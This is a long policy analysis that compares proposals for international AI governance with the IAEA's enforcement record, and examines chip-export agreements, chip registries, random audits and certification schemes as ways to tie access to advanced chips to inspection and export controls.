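Belfield's plan does more than Forethought's to address lax enforcement by allies. It might require countries to join his separate agreement on chip exports before entering the partnership, which would tie access to an enforcement duty that Forethought's good-standing rule lacks. If an ally later neglected that duty, Washington could switch off its API access without a vote. An ally whose licensed companies held the model weights would be harder to punish. The plan provides no hearing for a country that disputes the charge and no penalty for the United States.

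### Doubts about the project

MacAskill presents his plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. He has also become less sure that an international AGI project is desirable. He now thinks the speed-up from AI improving its own software may be smaller than he once expected, and that companies may solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, for ordinary commercial reasons. Both possibilities weaken the case for a monopoly whose main benefit is having time to slow down. Well-regulated private companies might also be more innovative and would concentrate less power. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but he considers it less feasible.

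The plan copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That promise may help the allies less this time. In the 1960s, people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which strengthened the Europeans' position in the later talks. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if its lead in AI is growing. By the time the new talks began, the United States might have superintelligence and little need for its partners' money or talent.

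A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, the forum version of Forethought's history, objected that a multilateral project would find it "hard, if not impossible" to stop the technology from spreading. The reader thought this might be enough to make the idea undesirable. MacAskill replied by proposing very strong security and divided model weights, starting with countries that already exchange secrets. But Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and dividing the weights would not stop a scientist who learned how to train the model from taking that knowledge to another country.

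## What the nuclear agency gives, demands and can take back

Forethought's draft treaty would require countries to stay "verifiably" below a training limit, but it creates no inspectors. Most proposals for an AI agency fill that gap by copying the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear technology and checks what they do with it.

The first US proposal was much stricter. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first and refused to surrender its veto, so the Baruch Plan failed.

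By December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear bombs. Instead of international ownership, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The IAEA opened on this basis in 1957. Its members kept their own nuclear programmes, and the permanent members of the Security Council kept their vetoes.

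### Help in exchange for inspection

Under the IAEA's Statute, a member that wants help with a peaceful nuclear project applies to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries now sit. The Agency can supply uranium, equipment and services itself or arrange for another member to supply them. In return, the applicant promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards on the project. Inspectors can examine the design of a reactor, demand its operating records, and have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to account for the material.

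These duties apply only to the project that receives help. A member that never asks for help owes no inspections under the Statute, and one that does ask could admit inspectors to a donated reactor while building a bomb at another site. The Agency also may not attach political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the Statute, which makes it hard to use aid to reward unrelated good behaviour.

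The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed most of this gap. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every other party to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, not just what the IAEA supplied. In exchange, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Four parties still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). A party can leave the treaty on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they were never obliged to open all their sites.

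### Who votes on a penalty

The Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach. The last row of the table comes from the UN Charter.

| Step | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board | IAEA staff | None |
| The Board finds non-compliance and calls on the country to correct it | Board of Governors | A majority of those voting |
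| The Board reports the breach to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council | Board of Governors | Compulsory on paper; in practice, a majority of those voting |
| The Board cuts aid, asks for materials and equipment back, or both | Board of Governors | A majority of those voting, after a "reasonable time" |
| The Agency suspends the country's membership rights | General Conference of all members, if the Board recommends it | Two-thirds of those voting |
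| The UN imposes sanctions | Security Council | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against |

Nobody has a veto inside the Agency. Each governor has one vote and abstentions do not count, so a divided Board can still find a country in breach. But the Agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop help that it gives or arranges and ask for a reactor's fuel back, though it has no way to collect the fuel if the government refuses.

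Suspending a member is harder. It applies only to members that have "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it, and it requires a two-thirds majority, so if 150 countries voted, 51 could block it. Even a member that hides plutonium keeps its vote until that majority decides to remove it. A member that owes two years' contributions, however, loses its vote automatically, much as at CERN.

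### The fuel bank's conditions

The Agency's most explicit conditional benefit is a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel for power plants, which is too weak for a bomb. The reserve is meant to reassure countries that they can rely on imported fuel and don't need enrichment plants, which could also make bomb material. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American group, if the IAEA could raise another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States provided or pledged that money, and the Board approved the reserve in December 2010. Kazakhstan stores the uranium. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a typical large reactor for about three years (IAEA, 2017).

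The IAEA will sell from the bank only to a member that meets five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants.
- It cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers the fuel.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report concluded that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
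- The Board is not considering any safeguards problem in that country.

The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The buyer may use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or transfer it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that an earlier draft required safeguards only on the bank's own uranium, which would have let in countries outside the NPT. The final version makes access to even one shipment depend on the country's whole nuclear programme.

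The last condition is the most useful for an AI consortium to copy. An unresolved question before the Board is enough to disqualify a country, even without proof that it cheated. The Director General decides whether an applicant qualifies, so the country's allies on the Board do not vote on its request. A member that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to clear up doubts quickly.

The bank gives the IAEA little leverage in practice, because it sells only to countries that no one else will supply. Iran would fail the last two conditions today, but it loses nothing because Russia provides the fuel for its power reactor at Bushehr. The bank also leaves countries free to build their own enrichment plants. None of the five conditions concerns export controls, so a country that let its companies sell enrichment equipment to a secret weapons programme abroad could still qualify.

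### North Korea and Syria

The IAEA's hardest cases show how long a country can keep its benefits after doubts arise. Iran appears twice because the Board dealt with two separate investigations.

| Country | Doubts arose | Board found a breach | Board reported it to the Security Council | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | Loss of non-medical aid, June 1994 |
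| Iran (secret enrichment) | August 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | UN sanctions, December 2006 |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | June 2011 | None |
| Iran (uranium traces) | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | Return of earlier UN sanctions by another route, September 2025 |

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), soon after inspections began, the Agency found that North Korea's declared plutonium and waste did not match its analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, and the Agency's Board found it in breach on 1 April 1993. The Security Council then asked North Korea to comply but attached no penalty. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan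 abstaining, according to a history on the website of UN-Oceans, a UN coordinating body.

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that stopped inspectors from working out the reactor's history. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended all aid to the country except medical projects. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA and claimed it no longer had to let inspectors work. The IAEA disagreed, but it had already withdrawn the main benefit it controlled. The aid was worth far less to the government than a bomb, and losing it gave North Korea one less reason to remain a member.

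Four months later the United States offered much more than the Board had taken away. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for new reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, plus fuel oil in the meantime. The deal sensibly required North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before key reactor parts arrived. Those parts were due in mid-2005, but the deal collapsed before then. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, 13 years after the Board's finding.

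Other governments could see the Agreed Framework as a reward for breaking the rules. Its defenders would answer that it kept North Korea's declared plutonium plants idle for eight years, which the loss of aid had not done.

The Board was slower and milder with Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, and the following April American officials told the IAEA that it had been an unfinished reactor. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, and Syria did not let them return. That November the Board still approved aid for a study of where Syria might build a nuclear power plant. It did not find Syria in breach until June 2011, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council took no action because Russia and China objected. Syria resumed some cooperation only in 2024, when President Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors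 take samples at a few related sites. The next government promised full access in 2025.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, another inspection agency, had a similar experience with Syria's chemical weapons. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger penalties in the Security Council, according to the policy researcher Akash Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). The IAEA never used its own power to suspend a member's rights in the cases of North Korea, Iran or Syria.

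### Iran since 2002

An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's Board took three years to find Iran in breach and another five months to report it to the Security Council. In December 2006 the Council imposed sanctions and ordered the IAEA to limit its aid to Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, and to some work on light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

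The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) reviews the aid project by project. Of the 55 projects open to Iran, 33 could continue, 12 could proceed only after Agency staff had checked each activity, and 10 had to stop. The Agency stopped helping Iran plan future nuclear power plants, set up a nuclear technology centre and use radiation to treat cables. It continued to help Iran make cancer medicines, test for foot-and-mouth disease, study Tehran's groundwater and run the Bushehr plant safely.

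The Board agreed to the cuts by consensus on 8 March 2007. Some members, including the United States and France, had wanted to go further, while a bloc of developing countries opposed the cuts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid*. DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reported that Iran claimed the cuts would not affect its enrichment work, and enrichment did continue. The Security Council had exempted fuel for light-water reactors, so Russia could still supply Bushehr, which was probably the most valuable nuclear benefit Iran received.

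Economic sanctions had more effect. Wasil credits them with bringing Iran into the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 because the first Trump administration thought it gave Iran too much and its inspections were weak, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran lost much of the promised relief while it was still complying, and from 2019 it exceeded the limits.

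By then inspectors were also asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions calling for cooperation, according to the IAEA (2025). It found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

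The Statute obliges the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the Board waited almost 15 months. Britain, France, Germany and the United States described the delays in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board held off in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The four governments concluded that waiting had achieved nothing.

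On 9 September 2026 the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) noted that the resolution imposed no new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Security Council action as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral. When the Council met on 27 October, both countries voted against discussing the matter, but no country can veto an agenda, and they lost by 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

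Iran argues that the attacks, and the threat of more, make admitting inspectors unsafe or impossible. In November, Russia, China and Iran said inspections could fully resume only with guarantees against new attacks, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. The argument has some force, because few governments would show inspectors a site they expected another country to bomb. But it does not explain why Iran also kept inspectors out of sites that nobody had attacked. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that Bushehr was the only exception.

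In a November report, the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Agency lacks information on about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent suitable for weapons. Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año sin* reports that the Agency had earlier estimated Iran could make up to ten bombs from this uranium.

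UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure called snapback in August. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI treaty could likewise withdraw benefits automatically unless members voted to restore them. However, Russia and China had to agree to snapback in advance, and both now deny that the sanctions are valid, which weakens enforcement.

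### Inspectors, suppliers and the veto

The inspectors have done better than this record of penalties suggests. They noticed North Korea's plutonium discrepancy within months of starting work. Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, visited over 1,400 facilities and other places, and reached conclusions about 179 states. The four governments behind the Iran resolution said that Grossi and his team had done their job and that the Board should now do its own.

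Supporters can point to the small number of nuclear powers as well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, and today there are nine. The IAEA deserves only part of the credit, since many countries that could have built bombs rely on American protection instead. Its inspectors have been better at tracking declared material than at finding secret sites. Exiles exposed Natanz, and foreign intelligence identified the Syrian reactor. An Additional Protocol, available since 1997, gives inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary. By May 2023, 135 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified it.

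Wasil similarly thinks that agencies like the IAEA provide valuable, trusted information but that enforcement depends on the major powers. He expects compliance to vary with politics, and he would use an AI agreement to buy time for safety research rather than to hold back advanced AI permanently.

Most enforcement against others happens outside the IAEA. The NPT bars its members from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A separate club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, works out which exports need control. Seven governments formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. It now has 48 members. Since 1992 its guidelines have required most buyers of reactors and fuel to accept safeguards, including inspections, on all their nuclear activities.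 This trade is worth far more than the IAEA's aid.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides whether to license a sale. The Group works by consensus, so a member accused of lax controls can block a decision against it. Suppliers can also waive the rules for a favoured customer, as they did for India in 2008 at American urging. Pierre Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of IAEA safeguards, objected to the special inspection agreement that India had negotiated, under which inspections would depend on whether India judged that it was receiving enough foreign fuel.

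Weak export controls allowed the network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until its exposure in 2003 and 2004. The network used workshops and trading companies in countries including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. In April 2004 the Security Council required every state to adopt export controls. A committee collects reports on states' progress, but the resolution sets no penalty for neglect, and countries do not lose their IAEA aid for poor enforcement.

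The Security Council can punish a country that ignores its sanctions, but only if no permanent member objects. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea, including illegal trade. Russia was by then accused of buying North Korean weapons.

An AI consortium that copied only the IAEA's Statute could refuse chips to a country that kept inspectors out, but would have no rule for a country that let smugglers through. To cover both cases, it would have to require good export controls as well as inspections as a condition of access. It could borrow the fuel bank's test and hold back new deliveries until any serious question about a member's customs enforcement was resolved. This would be quicker than proving deliberate neglect, but rivals could raise complaints just to delay one another's chips.

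## Advanced chips in exchange for inspection and export controls

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA that would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies would adopt some of its rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law.

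All these powers apply to developers. The list includes no reward for governments that admit inspectors or penalty for those that refuse. The IAEA could offer states uranium, equipment and training. An AI agency would start with nothing of its own to offer, but a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, which most governments want. Several later proposals would restrict sales of those chips to states that accept inspection.

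### An agency for standards and a treaty for chips

Haydn Belfield, who also proposed the US-led allied partnership, divides the work between two institutions. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would set standards, check compliance and share benefits, as the IAEA does. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

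Both depend on governments regulating their own developers first. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, and later they might need its approval. They would have to protect model weights from theft, and independent testers would examine each model before release. Owners of large data centres would report how customers used the chips and eventually admit auditors. A company that refused this oversight could lose the right to assemble a large cluster of chips.

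In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 operations as an emerging threshold for this kind of scrutiny, partly because an American executive order used it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed part of the basis for that description.

The agency would grow slowly out of the national institutes that already test frontier models. The institutes would share methods, and governments would turn the common practice into standards at AI summits. The agency would then compare companies' published safety policies with independent testers' findings, and try out remote monitoring. Visits to data centres would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

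The agency would help members with skills and computing infrastructure, and would support joint projects that use AI for public goods. But the benefit most likely to change a government's mind is the right to buy chips, which comes from the Secure Chips Agreement.

A country would qualify by making a verifiable commitment to follow the agency's standards and track its advanced chips, and then passing a check that it was doing so. To help enforce the system, it would also promise not to export such chips to countries that had failed the check.

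Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the agreement would cover less than 1 percent of chips made with the finest processes and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The agreement would need active help from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects both institutions to consist of American allies, without China. Chinese objections to American export controls, American fear of espionage and general hostility make Chinese membership unlikely.

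### How the suppliers would follow a chip

The first requirement is a chip registry. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer from the factory to the data centre, and eventually the chip's destruction. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their reports would cover most chips at the start of their lives. Illegal sales are more likely to happen later, among small resellers and freight companies, so they would have to report to the registry too.

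A chain of custody then records who is responsible for each chip at every moment. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is held accountable for it, so each company has a reason to check its customers.

Inspectors would then audit the registry at random. Suppose a country has registered 20,000 chips and 5 percent of them have left illegally. If inspectors choose *n* identity numbers by lot and ask to see those chips, their chance of finding at least one missing is about:

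1 − 0.95^n

If 5 percent of the chips were missing, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was gone. If only 1 percent were missing, they would have to check about 300 for the same chance. Belfield is therefore probably right that random audits would expose large diversions without a full count. The method works only if the holder cannot borrow chips or forge serial numbers before the visit, so inspectors need to arrive at short notice. According to Wasil, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can start a special inspection within 12 hours of announcing it.

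Later chips could include features that make them less useful to a smuggler. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would stop a buyer from joining them into a large training cluster. Under remote enforcement, a chip would need regular signed permission to keep working at full speed, and the supplier could withhold it. Multiparty control would let a large training run start only after several parties approved it.

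Response times could also help prove where a chip is. An official server sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. Smugglers cannot make a distant chip appear nearby, because they can delay the answer but not speed it up.

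Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to respond. If the server timing the response were in Europe, the extra delay would be closer to 80 milliseconds, so the move would be much easier to detect than he suggests. Moving a chip a short distance across a border would be harder to detect, because it might add only one or two milliseconds, which ordinary network traffic can also cause.

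These features would arrive gradually. Engineers still have to develop some of them, and older chips without them would stay in use for years.

### One country's path through the chip agreement

Veldia is a hypothetical small trading country with a busy port. It joins the Secure Chips Agreement, passes its check and buys 20,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100. A local reseller then ships 1,000 of them to a neighbour that has not passed. The table follows Belfield's plan step by step.

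| Step | What the plan provides | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Veldia joins | It adopts the agency's standards and promises to track its chips | How long it has to comply |
| It passes the check | It may import advanced chips in quantity | Who decides, and by what vote |
| It imports 20,000 chips | The registry records each transfer | Whether there is a limit on how many it may buy |
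| The reseller ships 1,000 abroad | The last recorded holder is responsible | Whether Veldia's government is responsible as well |
| Inspectors find chips missing | Random audits and a chain of custody | How much notice they give, and how many missing chips count as a breach |
| The suppliers punish Veldia | They stop selling it chips and can reconsider once it complies | Whether it gets a hearing, whether a small lapse earns a smaller penalty, and what happens to its remaining chips |

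The fourth step matters most for shirking. If Veldia's government knowingly licensed the shipment, it broke its own promise. If it failed to search the reseller's containers, the chain of custody leads to the reseller. Veldia could fine that company, declare the matter closed and let the next reseller do the same. The agreement could prevent this by making certification depend on results, for example by requiring each country to account for 99 percent of its registered chips. A government would then lose access for a persistent shortfall, and nobody would have to prove that the lapse was deliberate.

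The last step shows how slowly the penalty would take effect. Veldia still has 19,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months at 40 percent of capacity.

Belfield would answer that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, the performance of Veldia's cluster relative to the leaders would fall by three quarters in a year and a half. This would be a serious problem for a country that wanted to compete at the frontier, but one that only wanted to run existing models for its hospitals and ministries might hardly notice for years.

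Remote enforcement could make the penalty immediate. Belfield describes it as a way to disable diverted chips, but the same mechanism could slow or stop the 19,000 chips Veldia bought legally. Access to delivered chips would then be almost as easy to withdraw as API access. The chips would also be less attractive to buyers, especially governments that remember the American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models.

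The plan does not specify which benefits stop after a breach. Veldia might lose the right to buy chips but continue to receive the agency's training and technical help, which could be sensible if that help produced better customs officers.

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a system in which a country with lax rules could lose customers for its AI products as well as its supply of chips. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) instead of individual companies. It would be modeled on the international bodies that deal with civil aviation, shipping and money laundering.

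To earn a certificate, a country might have to license the training and release of models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Because 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, the smallest data centre that needs a licence is also about the smallest that could quickly train a model that needs one. Data centres would have to account for every advanced chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

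A country could fail certification because its rules were too weak or because it did not enforce them, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, which judges whether a country achieves eleven defined results against money laundering and terrorist financing.

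Participating states could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country chips and other materials for making AI.

This ties benefits to enforcement only if governments choose the stronger of two versions. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, labels them "basic" and "strong". In the basic version, each country decides whether to adopt the bars on trade with uncertified countries. A country that declines can keep its certificate and its access to other markets while still trading with them. In the strong version, a country must write the bars into its own law before it can get a certificate. The 2023 plan offers the strong version as an option, to begin after a period of notice.

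Under the strong version, sanctions are already written into national law and apply as soon as a country loses its certificate. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its own law and put its own certificate at risk, or persuade the other members to change the rules. After an ordinary treaty breach, each government has to find the political will to impose sanctions, and each would prefer to leave that burden to the others. Trager and colleagues point out that the strong version reverses this collective action problem, because governments would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing the agreement.

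A bar on imports is also easier to check than a promise to police smugglers, since anyone can read the law. Enforcing it is harder, because a customs officer can count chips in a container but cannot see whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Timber companies already trace certified wood from forest to shop, and digital marks can record a file's origin, but a company that uses an uncertified model has an incentive to omit those marks.

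The biggest danger is that a large member leaves. Suppose certified countries buy 80 percent of the world's AI products, and one that buys 30 percent leaves. The other members' laws require them to stop trading with it. A small member that sells mainly to that country must now give up either its best customer or its certificate. Each member that follows shrinks the remaining market and makes the next departure easier. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could start such a cascade and reduce the strong version to the basic one, if the agreement survived at all. Starting the strong version would also take more political will than starting the basic one. They still see reason for optimism because similar legal conditions have worked well in maritime rules.

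Poor countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would cost less than creating a regulator. Aviation offers a precedent. After auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the international aviation body arranged training by experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, and the country fixed the problem. Such help also makes failure more informative, because a government that has received money and trainers cannot so easily blame a lack of staff.

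Penalties can also be graduated. The Financial Action Task Force keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls that have agreed to improve and a "black list" for the worst cases. The United Arab Emirates, a trading hub, spent two years on the grey list and left it in February 2024 after reforms. A similar warning stage would suit Veldia. The suppliers could delay its next order while it explained the missing chips, and reserve the full ban for a country that did nothing.

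### Who should inspect the companies

Under the certification plan, national regulators would examine their own companies, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. This would protect commercial secrets, since foreign inspectors would rarely see inside a leading laboratory, but a government would be investigating companies it may want to see beat foreign rivals. Belfield's agency could inspect companies and data centres directly, which would make favouritism harder to hide but give rivals more chances to steal secrets. He regards the difference between the two plans as one of degree. A consortium could combine national inspection of models with international counts of chips.

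The certification plan has a wider gap because it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because arms control is slower to negotiate and private companies do most frontier work. A certified country could import chips for civilian use and move some to a military project. The organisation might notice that chips were missing from a licensed data centre, but it would have no right to search a military base for them.

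The IAIO's board would be hard to design because the leading AI states have fewer interests in common than the nuclear powers, which all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues consider reserving some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and keeping others for the rest. The reserved seats might persuade powerful states to join, but would also give them influence over their own certification.

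### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI to advance security and prosperity around the world. Members of the coalition would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and using export controls, among other measures, to stop outsiders from undercutting either effort.

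These commitments offset one another's weaknesses. Export controls make it harder for risky work to move to countries with looser rules, as it would under regulation alone. Sharing the benefits gives other countries something in return for the controls, which would otherwise look like an attempt to keep a valuable technology for a few rich countries.

The arrangement works only if members must keep all three promises to receive the benefits. If the coalition judged each promise separately, an ally could let chips pass through its ports to anyone and still keep its shared models and chip supply. But ending every benefit after one failure could harm a poor member with a good regulator and too few inspectors, which might lose its hospital software because of a smuggling ring.

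A middle course would make each benefit depend on the duty that protects it. A member that leaked chips would receive fewer chips, and one that failed to test its models would lose access to the most dangerous models. This would restrict the supply of whatever the member had shown it could not guard. It would work less well on a country that resold chips for profit and had little use for them at home, because that country would lose only its resale income.

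### A treaty whose duties begin with danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". "Conditional" has a different meaning here, because the condition is evidence of danger. Models above a computing threshold would undergo audits during development. If AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, found an unacceptable risk, the states concerned would have to make the developer pause.

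The treaty would cover civilian and military models, with no exception for an international laboratory such as MAGIC, and would need both the United States and China as members. Governments may find it easier to sign than a ban, because they would give up little until an institute found something alarming.

Much therefore depends on that finding, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science. A model that answers difficult questions about biology might still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, so a government could dispute almost any alarming result. Foreign institutes might also lack the security clearance to examine a model closely, so the decision to stop a national champion could fall to an institute funded by that company's own government.

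The authors discuss three ways to attract members: joint research, shared benefits and trade. They consider the last two the most promising, but their recommended provisions include none of the three. A country that joined would accept audits, reporting rules for cloud companies and a possible pause, and would get only a safer world in return. The review does mention Trager and colleagues' trade bars as a powerful incentive if the United States and China both adopted them. Adding those bars would also let the treaty penalize a state that ignored an order to pause.

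Scholefield and colleagues rate customs records and financial intelligence as the most feasible ways to track chips, ahead of satellites, inspections and special hardware. Such records would be useful in a case like Veldia's, where the illegal act is a sale. They would also show which country's officials had cleared the shipment.

### Smugglers, rival chips and resentment

Restricting chips raises the price that excluded buyers will pay for them, and therefore the reward for smuggling. Belfield replied in 2024 that diversion was relatively small and that the incentive already existed under American export controls. The estimate that more than 100,000 restricted chips reached China that year suggests he understated the diversion. His point about the existing incentive is stronger, and he could have taken it further. A transit country now loses little by ignoring smuggling, but under a well-written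 chip agreement it could lose its own supply. The agreement might therefore reduce smuggling even while raising smugglers' prices, provided that auditors could trace chips to the country they were diverted through.

Excluded countries could also make their own chips. The present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and Belfield expects a complete Chinese alternative to take years if not decades. For a country like Veldia, however, it matters more whether another supplier will sell to it. Chips two generations old might meet most of its needs. Once China or another outside supplier offered such chips without inspection, a decertified Veldia would lose only the added performance of the best chips. Tight controls could bring such a supplier sooner by guaranteeing rival manufacturers a market. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly warns that too much American control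 would shut American companies out of major foreign markets.

More efficient training also weakens the scheme, as it does MAGIC's limit. The 1,000 chips that left Veldia could train a more capable model each year, so an audit standard that allows 5 percent losses would become far too lenient. Belfield concedes that his plans make much less sense if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to train across scattered sites. Supporters can reply that better methods help certified developers too, so the leaders stay ahead. That should somewhat reassure governments worried about falling behind, but it does little to address concerns about what a smaller group could do with a dangerous model.

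The most lasting difficulty may be resentment that five suppliers would decide who may own advanced chips. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to object to limits, and compares the likely complaints to those about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. American allies can also take offence. The Hudson Institute cites the reactions of Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania to an American system that sorted chip buyers into tiers.

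He answers that the controls already exist and will probably stay. A country they shut out has no sure way back, whereas the agreement would give it a published standard to meet. That would be an improvement for a government able to meet the standard, as long as suppliers honoured it, but they might not. Trager and colleagues would treat certification as necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because suppliers have other political reasons to refuse a sale. A government could therefore admit inspectors and police its ports but still be refused chips.

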